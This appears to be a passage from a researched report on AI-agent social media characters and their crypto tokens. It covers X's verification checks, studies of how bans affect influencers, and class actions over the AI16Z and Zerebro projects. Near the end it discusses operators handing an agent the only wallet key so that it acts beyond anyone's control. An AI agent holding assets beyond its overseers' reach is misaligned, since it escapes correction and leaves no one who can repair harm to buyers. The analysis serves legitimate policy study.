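Whether that is enough depends on how quickly X removes the accounts that pass. Suppose each check adds $5 to the cost of an account. In the follower model, an account earns $5 in its first day, so the check makes the business unprofitable if X bans accounts within a day. If accounts last ten days and earn $500 each, the owner can easily afford the check. An agent with no operator would need a person's help to pass, however much money it had, but it would face the check only if X's systems flagged it.

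### The price for anonymous people

Some people have good reasons to hide their names, such as a worker who criticizes an employer or a woman whose former husband is looking for her. A selfie video connects a face to an account, so they may reasonably fear that a leak or a court order would identify them. If they refuse to record one, X may be unable to distinguish them from bots that can't.

The risk depends on the method. Apple's face and fingerprint readers check for a match on the phone and send the app only the result, so X doesn't need to receive a picture. X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera, which Hutchinson thinks could be less intrusive. An identity document poses the greatest risk to anonymous users, because it gives X, or a company working for it, their legal name.

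Other platforms reward users for passing checks. Smith (2026), in *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans*, describes a badge that Meta introduced to counter scammers using generative AI. Facebook users get it by submitting selfies. They can keep their accounts without the badge, but readers may come to distrust people who don't have one. Babbs and Stewardson (2026), in *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, say the badge proves that platforms can offer free verification, but that Meta's version falls short. They want Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to set standards for how robust such schemes must be.

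The lack of a camera check can also hurt anonymous people. PiunikaWeb collected complaints from suspended users, some of whom said their accounts were private or barely posted. During the July campaign, one user got a suspended account back about 12 hours after asking for a review, according to Search Engine Journal. A person in that position might well prefer to wave at a camera, if X offered the check before suspending the account.

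## What bans did to human influencers

Platforms were banning famous people for years before anyone ran an AI character on X, and researchers have measured the effects of those bans far more carefully than the effects of suspending an agent. Most of the people studied were political commentators, conspiracy theorists or extremists. There is good evidence about how much attention they lost, but very little about money.

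### 165 bans of 101 people

*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans by Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube between January 2016 and September 2021. The researchers searched Reddit post titles for phrases such as "was banned from" and checked each case against news reports. Of the 165 bans, 110 were permanent and 116 were for hate, harassment or incitement to violence.

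The study measured attention through Google searches for the person and views of the person's Wikipedia article. Neither depends on where the person posts. If a commentator moved from YouTube to Telegram and kept the public's interest, both measures should stay roughly level. But they can miss loyal fans, who may watch every video without searching for the name.

Because interest in most famous people fades eventually, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared each banned person with people whom platforms banned later but had not banned yet:

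effect = (banned person's attention after ÷ before) ÷ (comparison group's attention after ÷ before) − 1

Suppose searches for a banned person fall from 100 a day to 40, while searches for the comparison group fall from 100 to 80. The effect is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 − 1, or −50%.

Attention rose sharply in the month before a ban and the month of the ban, then declined. After 12 months, searches were 63% lower than they would have been without the ban (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%), and Wikipedia views were 43% lower (24% to 57%).

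Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the true effects are probably larger than their estimates, because any scandal that led to a ban would also have drawn attention to the person and hidden part of the loss. The estimates could instead be too large if the comparison group, people whom platforms had not yet banned, was gaining attention. But attention to the two groups moved in parallel until the month before the ban, which makes this less of a worry.

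The effects varied with the person and the reason for the ban. A negative number in the table means the first group lost more attention than the second.

| Comparison | Difference in searches | Difference in Wikipedia views |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known people and less-known people | −59% | −34% |
| Bans for misinformation or manipulation and other bans | −60% | −49% |
| Temporary bans and permanent bans | +13%, not significant | −5%, not significant |

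These figures compare groups and don't measure the total effect of a ban. For example, if a ban left a less-known person with half of the expected searches, it would leave a well-known person with about a fifth. A year before the ban, the well-known group averaged 12,977 Wikipedia views a day and the others averaged 100. The result for misinformation is based on only 23 bans. Politicians, media personalities and internet personalities did not differ reliably from one another.

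The study does not establish that temporary bans work as well as permanent ones. The interval for the difference in searches between the two runs from −46% to +135%, so if permanent bans leave 37% of the expected searches, temporary bans could leave as much as 87%. Equal effectiveness would be useful to platforms, since a short ban is easier to justify.

### Followers who move and followers who stay

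In June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 communities, mostly over hate speech. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) followed 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular ones. Of these members, 15.6% left Reddit, compared with 1.8% of regular users of three large communities that stayed open. The remaining members' comments became 4.1% less toxic, as scored by software, but 5% of users became over 70% more toxic. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis by the same group, had estimated the drop in toxicity at 6.6% without using a comparison group.

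Most people stayed on the site they were used to, even after it closed a place they visited every month, so most of a suspended persona's followers would probably stay on X too.

Some users move to another site after a ban. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) describes how Reddit bans in June 2015 sent so many people to its competitor Voat that Voat's servers crashed. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) cites cases in which roughly half of Voat's QAnon users moved to a site called Poal after Voat shut down, and members of the Reddit community The_Donald posted less on their new site but became more toxic there. Announcements of a move can mislead, since *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) found that talk of migrating to Voat and activity on Voat did not always rise together.

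Banned influencers who move to another platform usually reach a smaller audience there. In *Deplatforming the far-right* (2021), Kaiser and a colleague checked which of 11,198 YouTube channels had disappeared over 22 months, then looked for the far-right ones on BitChute, a video site with looser rules. BitChute did not make up for the reach those channels had lost on YouTube. Bans may also improve the original platform. According to Tech Policy Press, misinformation on Twitter fell after the company removed many accounts following the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

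Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, had a different result when it went offline for about six weeks that winter. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, found that its users were as active on fringe sites as before. In the 2024 study, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a ban mostly removes the attention that comes from other people sharing someone's posts. Many people saw Alex Jones, a conspiracy theorist, on Twitter this way, whereas people on Parler had gone there to find figures like him. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the one careful study of bans and money surprisingly well.

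### The one study that followed the money

*Does Deplatforming Work?* (Klinenberg, 2022) linked 79 far-right creators' YouTube and BitChute accounts to their Bitcoin wallets. YouTube removed creators at different times, which helped separate the effect of a ban from general trends. After a ban, a creator's weekly Bitcoin revenue rose by 30% and views on BitChute rose by 50%. These gains replaced about 65% of the revenue lost from YouTube but only 5.9% of the lost views.

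For every $1,000 and 100,000 views a creator lost, they regained about $650 and 5,900 views through BitChute. That is roughly 11 cents per view regained, compared with one cent per view lost. The few people who followed a creator to BitChute were apparently also the most willing to pay, though some of the money may have come from new donors angry about the ban.

Klinenberg (2024) kept the 30% and 50% estimates in the journal version of the paper and concluded that bans reduce both total views and total revenue. He told The Forward, in *How to fight far-right extremism?*, that some creators got a spike in donations after a ban, but that they lost revenue and viewers overall.

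No other known study compares a banned person's income before and after, and none covers gifts of memecoins. Klinenberg's 79 creators also had political supporters, who may be more loyal than people who enjoy a joke account. But other evidence suggests that creators can earn money without a platform's help. Fast Company Middle East's *Demonetizing extreme YouTube creators may not stop them from earning money* describes a Cornell Tech study in which 68% of alt-right and similar channels used merchandise, donation sites, affiliate deals or other outside income, compared with 60% of all channels.

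A platform that holds users' money can freeze it as well as suspend their accounts. After the Capitol attack, the streaming service DLive did both to people who had streamed the riot, according to Coda Story. Extremists had earned as much as $90,000 on DLive in less than a year.

### Supporters' accounts and free publicity

*How can we combat online misinformation?* (Johansson, Enock and colleagues, 2022) describes "minion accounts" that keep spreading a banned leader's message. Some leaders also send their followers to another platform before they are banned. A ban can also bring publicity through the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something makes more people look for it.

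In 2022, platforms removed the accounts of Andrew Tate, an influencer known for his misogyny. Tate gave his supporters a financial reason to spread his message. *Ideological Entrepreneurs and Disinformation* (Monaci and Persico, 2026) reports that he sold online courses on making money and promoted them through multilevel marketing. One channel that shared his content got round bans by using affiliate marketing, in which the promoter earns a commission on sales, and drew nearly 300 million views.

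Supporters without such an incentive may do less. *Censorship in Democracy* (2024), a study of a European ban on slanted news outlets, identified 389 users who had interacted with the outlets and opened new Twitter accounts after the ban. They posted 2,043 tweets, about five each, and leaving them out did not change the study's results. But this is weak evidence about supporters who already had accounts, who are best placed to repost a banned person's material.

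Monaci and Persico argue that temporary suspensions can make controversial people more popular. They tracked the volume of posts about Tate, Jones and the activist Laura Loomer for 12 months after platforms removed them. Their argument seems to conflict with Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' results, but people can post more about somebody while fewer people search for him. Three cases are also weak evidence against the other study's 165, especially since Tate's arrest in Romania would have kept him in the news even without a ban.

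### When accounts came back

ElizaOS's token more than doubled when X restored its accounts. Some commentators also got more attention after Twitter restored theirs. Desblancs-Patel (2023), in *Evaluating the Effects of Temporary Twitter Suspensions of High-Profile Twitter Users*, studied five Americans and Canadians whom Twitter suspended in 2022. Their first posts back were unusually popular. Tucker Carlson's first 20 averaged four times as many likes as his earlier posts, and Jordan Peterson's averaged 17 times as many. The table's comparison of likes excludes those 20 posts.

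| Person | Time away | Change in average likes | Change in followers in the first month back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker Carlson | About a month | +30% | +300,000 |
| Charlie Kirk | About five weeks | +30% | +50,000 |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | Nearly 11 months | +200% | +82,000 |
| Jordan Peterson | Nearly 5 months | +150% | +526,000 |
| Dave Rubin | A few days | −30% | −3,000 |

During the suspensions, supporters mostly talked about the influencers less, and mentions of Kirk, Greene and Peterson fell steeply. Existing supporters were no more enthusiastic after the influencers returned than before. The extra popularity came from people who had not reposted them in the earlier sample.

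These gains are hard to attribute to the suspensions. The thesis does not compare the five people's likes with those of similar commentators who never lost their accounts. Elon Musk also restored Greene and Peterson, who had the largest percentage gains in likes, just after he bought Twitter, when the site was changing in ways that probably helped them.

Suspension does not seem to have changed how people posted, either. *I'll be back* (2021) found that restored accounts posted in much the same tone as before.

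Days after Greene and Peterson returned, Musk announced a "general amnesty" for suspended accounts. Fortune (2022) reports that it excluded people who had broken the law or "engaged in egregious spam". Although most commentators could benefit from the amnesty, it probably didn't cover an AI character that Twitter had suspended for spamming.

### How an AI character differs

Most differences between a banned commentator and an AI character suggest that the character would lose more attention after a ban. The main exception is that its token holders have money at stake, which may give them a reason to keep following it.

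An AI character depends heavily on people who come across it by chance. Truth Terminal grew because Andreessen and others introduced it to new people, and a memecoin's price depends on a steady supply of new buyers. If bans mostly remove casual attention, a suspension should hurt a character's token more than its donations, which come from people who already care about it. A character that raises money only through donations may keep much of its income, as the creators Klinenberg studied did.

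Carlson had a television programme while he was off Twitter, Greene had a seat in Congress and a second account, and Peterson had a large YouTube channel, so each could stay in the news. An AI character usually has no other career and is generally known only for its posts. Suspending it should therefore be more effective, because its followers would have fewer reminders that it existed. However, the character has no living expenses, and its operator can keep the model and try again a year later.

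An AI agent's ability to post on many networks at once makes a suspension less effective, but perhaps not by much. A model can run accounts on a dozen networks for little more than the cost of one, in several languages and at any hour. Human influencers are slower, but they can also repost a video on several sites. The creators Klinenberg studied could post elsewhere but recovered few of their lost views because they had difficulty finding an audience, which writing faster does not solve. Software can also open replacement accounts on X, but a character loses followers each time.

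Token holders, by contrast, have a reason to keep talking about a suspended character, much as Tate's affiliates had a reason to share his videos. But only the largest holders would gain much from running a campaign to do so. If a campaign raised the token's price by 1%, someone with $500 of the token would gain $5 on paper, while someone with $500,000 would gain $5,000.

An affiliate earns a commission on each sale and can keep promoting the same course for years, but a token holder makes money only by selling the token, and after that has no stake in the character. Token holders may therefore make a suspension less effective for the first few days, when a campaign could attract buyers. If the price keeps falling, they have a reason to sell before everyone else, which would make the loss worse.

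It is unclear whether a suspended AI agent would attract as much public sympathy as a suspended human influencer. Carlson and Peterson could present their suspensions as attacks on a political side that millions of people already belonged to. An AI character has no such side to appeal to, though the #FreeBankr campaign showed that cryptocurrency users will sometimes support a bot.

Temporary suspensions may be less useful against an AI character than against a person. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that suspensions work partly through deterrence, because people who have lost an account once avoid breaking the rules again. Suspending an AI character's account would have to deter its operator, who may care less about that account than Peterson did about his own.

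## Lawsuits against operators, and the position of donors

A lawsuit can threaten an operator's savings, which she will care about even if she doesn't much mind losing an AI character's account. It can also reach tokens that X has no control over. In 2026, buyers of two AI agents' tokens brought class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many, in New York. One project settled by handing over all the money it had left. The other case, over an agent called Zerebro, has no known ruling or settlement.

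### The buyers of AI16Z

Gorka Pikabea, who lives in Spain, sued Eliza Labs, its founder Shaw Walters, Sebastian Quinn-Watson and the project's DAO on 20 April 2026, according to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*. He wanted to represent everyone who had bought AI16Z, or the ELIZAOS token that replaced it, since the launch on 24 October 2024. His lawyers identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses. The number of people who lost money may be smaller, since one person can own several wallets.

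Pikabea mainly alleged that the project had advertised a venture fund run by an independent AI agent, while Walters and other insiders were in control. The agent was called "Marc AIndreessen", and Pikabea said neither Marc Andreessen nor his firm had authorized the use of their names. According to Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud*, Pikabea also accused the creators of diverting money to insiders.

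One piece of Pikabea's evidence, a Protos article of 30 October 2024 reporting that people operated the agent, could have helped the defence. It appeared six days after the launch, so most of the class probably bought when the supposed secret was already public. Pikabea could have answered that few buyers had read Protos, and that one news article does not cancel a project's own advertising.

Pikabea's other allegations did not depend on who ran the agent. According to ClaimDepot, he said Walters promised in November 2024 not to create another coin while already working on one. When Walters released the new coin, an older coin with almost the same name lost about 87% of its value. A wallet linked to a managing partner had allegedly sold just before the announcement. Pikabea also objected to the 2025 token swap, in which 40% of the new supply went to private investors, the team and entities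 that the defendants allegedly controlled.

According to the complaint, the token had fallen 92% from its peak by March 2025, three months before X suspended the project's accounts. By the end of that year, holders had lost over 98%. The lawsuit came too late to protect the token's value and could only distribute what was left.

Walters announced the settlement in early August, about three and a half months after Pikabea sued. According to The Block, he called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project could not afford to fight it. The project gave a group of holders its remaining treasury and other available funds. Walters told everyone else to expect no buybacks or further support. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's total value at about $305,000, down from $2.5 billion, and reported that Walters said he owned none of the token.

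No judge or jury decided whether any of the allegations were true. The settlement is weak evidence that they were, because a project that can't pay its lawyers may have to settle even if the allegations are false. It is also unclear how much the holders got. If the treasury had held $1 million and the lawyers had taken a third (both figures invented for illustration), each of the 3,945 wallets would have received about $170.

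The settlement ended the token and the foundation behind it, but not the software. Walters said he owned the intellectual property and would start again without a token. X had kept him off the site for six months without ending the token or the foundation, though that was presumably not its aim.

### Beckwith v. Yu

Burwick Law, the firm that represented Pikabea, filed the Zerebro case on 9 February 2026. Its Canadian client, Jonathan Beckwith, accuses founders Jeffy Yu and Agustín Cortes of selling an imaginary AI project while secretly trading against the people who bought its token. *Complaint for Damages* (Burwick, 2026) sets out his allegations over 65 pages, with wallet addresses and transaction records, but no court has tested the allegations.

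Yu and Cortes described Zerebro as an autonomous agent that could post, make art and use financial services with little human help. Beckwith says Zerebro controlled neither its wallets nor its social media accounts, and that everything it did required "human configuration, scripting, and manual oversight". Even an agent that runs independently has to be configured by someone first, so a court would need to know how much manual oversight Zerebro had.

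Beckwith also says that ZerePy, the project's toolkit for developers, never existed in usable form. His own exhibits include Yu's announcement of its release, with a link to the code, and a chart of programmers' changes to the code in late 2024 and early 2025. He dismisses those changes as cosmetic, which an expert could check because the repository was public.

The allegations about money are more detailed. The wallet that created the token in October 2024 bought 153 million units in the same transaction and eventually acquired about 171 million, or 17% of the supply. *Complaint for Damages* calls this "effectively zero cost". On Pump.fun's standard terms, the first purchase would have cost 5 SOL, then worth less than $1,000, so the phrase is only a slight exaggeration. Beckwith says the holding was worth tens of millions of dollars at the peak.

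He says the founders then spread the tokens across many wallets to hide how much they owned. On 25 November, 230,000 tokens passed through a chain of wallets into ten new ones, each of which received exactly 22,991. All ten traded heavily and sent their proceeds to the same place by 6 December. Ten unrelated owners would be unlikely to do this, so the pattern is good evidence that one person or program controlled the wallets.

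Beckwith's claim that each wallet made about $200,000 is harder to believe. If 171 million tokens were worth less than $100 million at the peak, then 22,991 of them were worth less than $13,500. Each wallet would have had to earn about 15 times the peak value of its tokens in under two weeks. Very active trading or other money in the wallets might account for the profits, but the defence would surely ask for an explanation.

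Linking the wallets to the founders is also difficult. Beckwith's lawyers call the wallet that collected the proceeds "Agustin Offboarding Wallet 3", but the label doesn't prove who owns it, since a blockchain address doesn't include its owner's name. Their better evidence is a public statement by Cortes, which they say identified the wallet as the development team's. Yu has said that certain wallets belonged to Cortes, whereas Beckwith says both men controlled them.

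The founders' network allegedly sent more than $12 million to exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken, or to services that move tokens between blockchains. The lawyers estimate the total taken at about $50 million, but the $12 million is what they say they can trace. The traced amount matters more in practice because large exchanges usually know their customers' names and a court can order them to provide records.

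Beckwith also alleges that Yu staged his own death on a livestream in May 2025, and that a memorial token then reached about $100 million before losing over 99% of its value. ABA Journal's *Crypto founder who allegedly staged his death* repeats the main accusation but adds no evidence. If the accusation is true, the token briefly sold very well because buyers thought its promoter would never return. A suspended agent's token might sell well for the same reason.

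### How a court can reach a wallet

A judge has powers over an operator that X lacks. She cannot move tokens on a blockchain herself, but she can order the person with the key to move them and punish a refusal with fines or jail. She can also award damages that the person must pay from other property, such as a house or a bank account.

Beckwith asks for a full accounting of every wallet that received or held the proceeds. He also asks for a constructive trust, under which the founders would have to treat those assets as belonging to the buyers. Finally, he wants the founders to publish corrections, including pinned notices, on the social media accounts they used for promotion. They could not do that on X if X had suspended those accounts.

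A plaintiff needs someone to sue, a court with authority over that person, a legal wrong and enough money to make the lawsuit worthwhile. The table applies most of these tests to Zerebro's founders and to other people and agents discussed earlier.

| Possible target | Known person or organization? | Apparent legal wrong | Money within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerebro's founders | Yes | Alleged fraud and false advertising | Over $12 million allegedly traced |
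| Truth Terminal's foundation | Yes | None known | A wallet whose keys people hold |
| GOAT's anonymous creator | No | None obvious | Unknown |
| The scammers who promoted CLAWD | No | Impersonation and probably fraud | Unknown |
| An agent that alone holds its key | Perhaps a former operator | Depends on what it did | The former operator's own assets |

Establishing a court's authority over a defendant can be difficult even when his identity is known. *Complaint for Damages* lists Cortes's home as San Francisco and Yu's as unknown. To justify suing in New York, Beckwith's lawyers cite a buyer there who lost $10,435.41, Coinbase's New York licence, and an NFT marketplace in the city that the founders used. Two of the six claims cover only people who lived in New York when they bought, and the lawyers say they will look for someone from that group to represent it.

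These cases are also slow to begin. Pikabea sued almost 18 months after AI16Z's launch, and Beckwith more than 15 months after Zerebro's. The CLAWD token that scammers promoted collapsed within days. A suspension can stop posts while people are still buying, but a lawsuit usually begins after they have lost their money. The prospect of a lawsuit might deter an operator, but only if she expects buyers to find her.

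### X as a plaintiff

X can also sue account owners for money instead of merely closing their accounts. It did so in September 2026, over at least $278,000 in creator payouts to Bitcoin-themed accounts. People ran those accounts, so the case does not show how a court would treat an AI agent.

X had done something similar before, when it sued eight people it accused of posting inauthentic content, faking engagement and selling automation tools to increase their payouts, according to Storyboard18's *X sues eight individuals in U.S. court over alleged abuse*. X said it would act "no matter where bad actors are located".

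X is well placed to recover its own payouts, because it has payment records and a contract with the recipients. It would have a much weaker claim to an agent's donations or creator fees, which came from other people. Those people could sue if the operator had misled them, but X would have to show a loss of its own.

### When the machine really is autonomous

Both class actions rely partly on the claim that an AI agent was less independent than its promoters said. This claim helps the buyers because, if true, it shows that the advertising was false and identifies people who were responsible for what the agent appeared to do. If the agent had really been independent, the buyers might have had more trouble deciding whom to blame.

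An operator could be safer in court with a less controllable machine, because the wrong in these claims is deception, and the law can punish a company for overstating or understating its use of automation. Law360's *Papaya Owes $719M, Atty Fees In Gaming False Ad Case* reports that a judge ordered Papaya Gaming to give up $719 million, on top of a $420 million jury verdict, over claims that its games depended on skill and did not use bots, when they allegedly did.

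These complaints also arise outside cryptocurrency. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* describes cases in which investors say a company relabelled ordinary software as AI. One concerns Oddity Tech, a beauty company. A short seller (an investor betting that the share price would fall) called its AI a basic questionnaire.

Zerebro's founders could still face some of the claims against them even if the agent were truly autonomous. If they secretly held 17% of the supply and traded with themselves to make the token look popular, they deceived buyers whether or not the agent acted on its own. Pikabea's complaint about the token swap would survive for the same reason. The operator of a truly autonomous agent might also be liable for releasing it carelessly, but that would require a different argument about what harm the operator should have foreseen.

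The harder case is an operator who truthfully says she has given up control of her agent. Nobody can sue her for lying about its autonomy. If a court holds her liable on other grounds, it can take her own money, but it can't make her hand over a key she doesn't have. False-advertising law gives operators a reason to describe their agents accurately, and one way to make the word "autonomous" accurate is to give the agent the only key. This incentive could make AI agents harder to control. A rule that made operators responsible for an agent's promises, however much control they kept, would remove much of it.

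### Memecoins and the securities regulator

Neither class action includes a claim under federal securities law. Pikabea relied on New York and California consumer law, negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment. Beckwith's claims are similar but add fraud and breach of contract.

The current US position on memecoins helps explain why. On 17 March 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments such as shares, issued an interpretation of how its laws apply to cryptocurrency, according to Goodwin Procter's *SEC Issues Interpretation on Crypto Assets*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission joined it. Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* reports that the two agencies treat memecoins as "digital collectibles", the same category as digital trading cards.

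Mondaq's *The SEC's New Framework for Crypto Assets Under Howey* explains that such collectibles have no built-in right to income or profits and usually get their value from their artistic, social or cultural significance. They are generally not securities, except for some that give buyers a fractional interest.

Under the *Howey* test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case, people buy an investment contract when they put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from others' efforts. Chapman and Cutler's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Interpretation on Crypto Assets* (2026) notes that the sale of a token that is not itself a security can still create an investment contract if the issuer's promises lead buyers to expect such profits.

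GOAT looks like a collectible under this approach. A stranger made it, and Truth Terminal endorsed it as a joke without promising that anyone would build a business. AI16Z is a better candidate for an investment contract because the project offered an AI-managed fund. Zerebro may be an even better one if, as Beckwith alleges, its founders told buyers that fees from their products would support the token's value.

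Chapman and Cutler add that an investment contract can end when the issuer fulfils its promises or abandons them. Walters's announcement that the token was dead might therefore affect how securities law treats later sales, if AI16Z involved an investment contract. It presumably would not excuse earlier conduct.

Under this interpretation, buyers of ordinary memecoins can expect little help from the SEC. They can still sue under laws against fraud and deceptive advertising, as both groups did, but they must themselves find a lawyer and a defendant who can pay.

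### Could a buyer sue Marc Andreessen?

A rich patron is usually easier for plaintiffs to find than an anonymous coin creator, and has more money. But Andreessen gave Truth Terminal the grant three months before a stranger created GOAT, and he denied any connection to the coin.

A buyer who lost money on GOAT would need to show that Andreessen had done something wrong, and giving a gift to an artist's chatbot is not wrongdoing. Fraud requires a false statement or other deception, and people who help with someone else's fraud are generally liable only if they know about it. There is no known evidence that Andreessen deceived GOAT's buyers or knowingly helped anyone else do so.

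Andreessen's connection to AI16Z was slighter. He acknowledged the project in a post on X within days of its launch, and ClaimDepot reports that Pikabea blamed this single post for raising the token's market value to $80 million. Pikabea did not name Andreessen as a defendant and portrayed him as someone whose reputation the project had used without permission.

Paid promoters are in a different position. Suppose a famous investor accepts a million LAMP tokens from the lighthouse keeper's operator, tells her followers that LAMP is the future of money without mentioning the payment, and sells while they are buying. Knowing about the payment would have affected how they judged her advice. Under US consumer law, endorsers are generally expected to disclose such payments. Securities law also has a disclosure rule for paid promoters, but it applies only to securities, so it would not cover LAMP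 if LAMP were classified as a collectible.

Buyers have recovered money from promoters before, though not much. *SafeMoon Settlement* (Levine, 2026) describes three proposed settlements for people who bought the SafeMoon token between March 2021 and November 2023. The boxer and YouTuber Jake Paul would pay $200,000, and the internet commentator Daniel "Keemstar" Keem would pay $90,000. About $12 million would come from the bankruptcy trustee of SafeMoon's US company. The two promoters would supply roughly 2% of the total, more than five years after the first purchases.

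Supporters of making donors liable could argue that a large donor can do more than anyone else to make an obscure agent rich, and can easily afford to investigate the agent first. An agent that has received a large gift may also keep running after its operator and its platform have lost control of it. If nobody else is left to pay for the damage, it seems fairer for the donor to pay than for the victims to bear the loss.

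A donor often can't predict what strangers will do with an agent's fame. In July 2024, Andreessen would have had to foresee that somebody would create a coin based on the chatbot's jokes and that thousands of people would buy it. A rule broad enough to hold him responsible for that could also discourage grants to artists and researchers. Cautious donors might stop giving, while others could send cryptocurrency from anonymous wallets, making them harder for plaintiffs to identify.

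Holding donors liable for promoting a token is easier to justify than holding them liable for the gift itself. A donor who is paid to praise a token, or secretly owns a lot of it, knows about the conflict of interest and can easily disclose it. A court could also reasonably hold a donor liable if she keeps funding an agent that she knows is cheating people. On the published facts, Andreessen's grant fits neither case.
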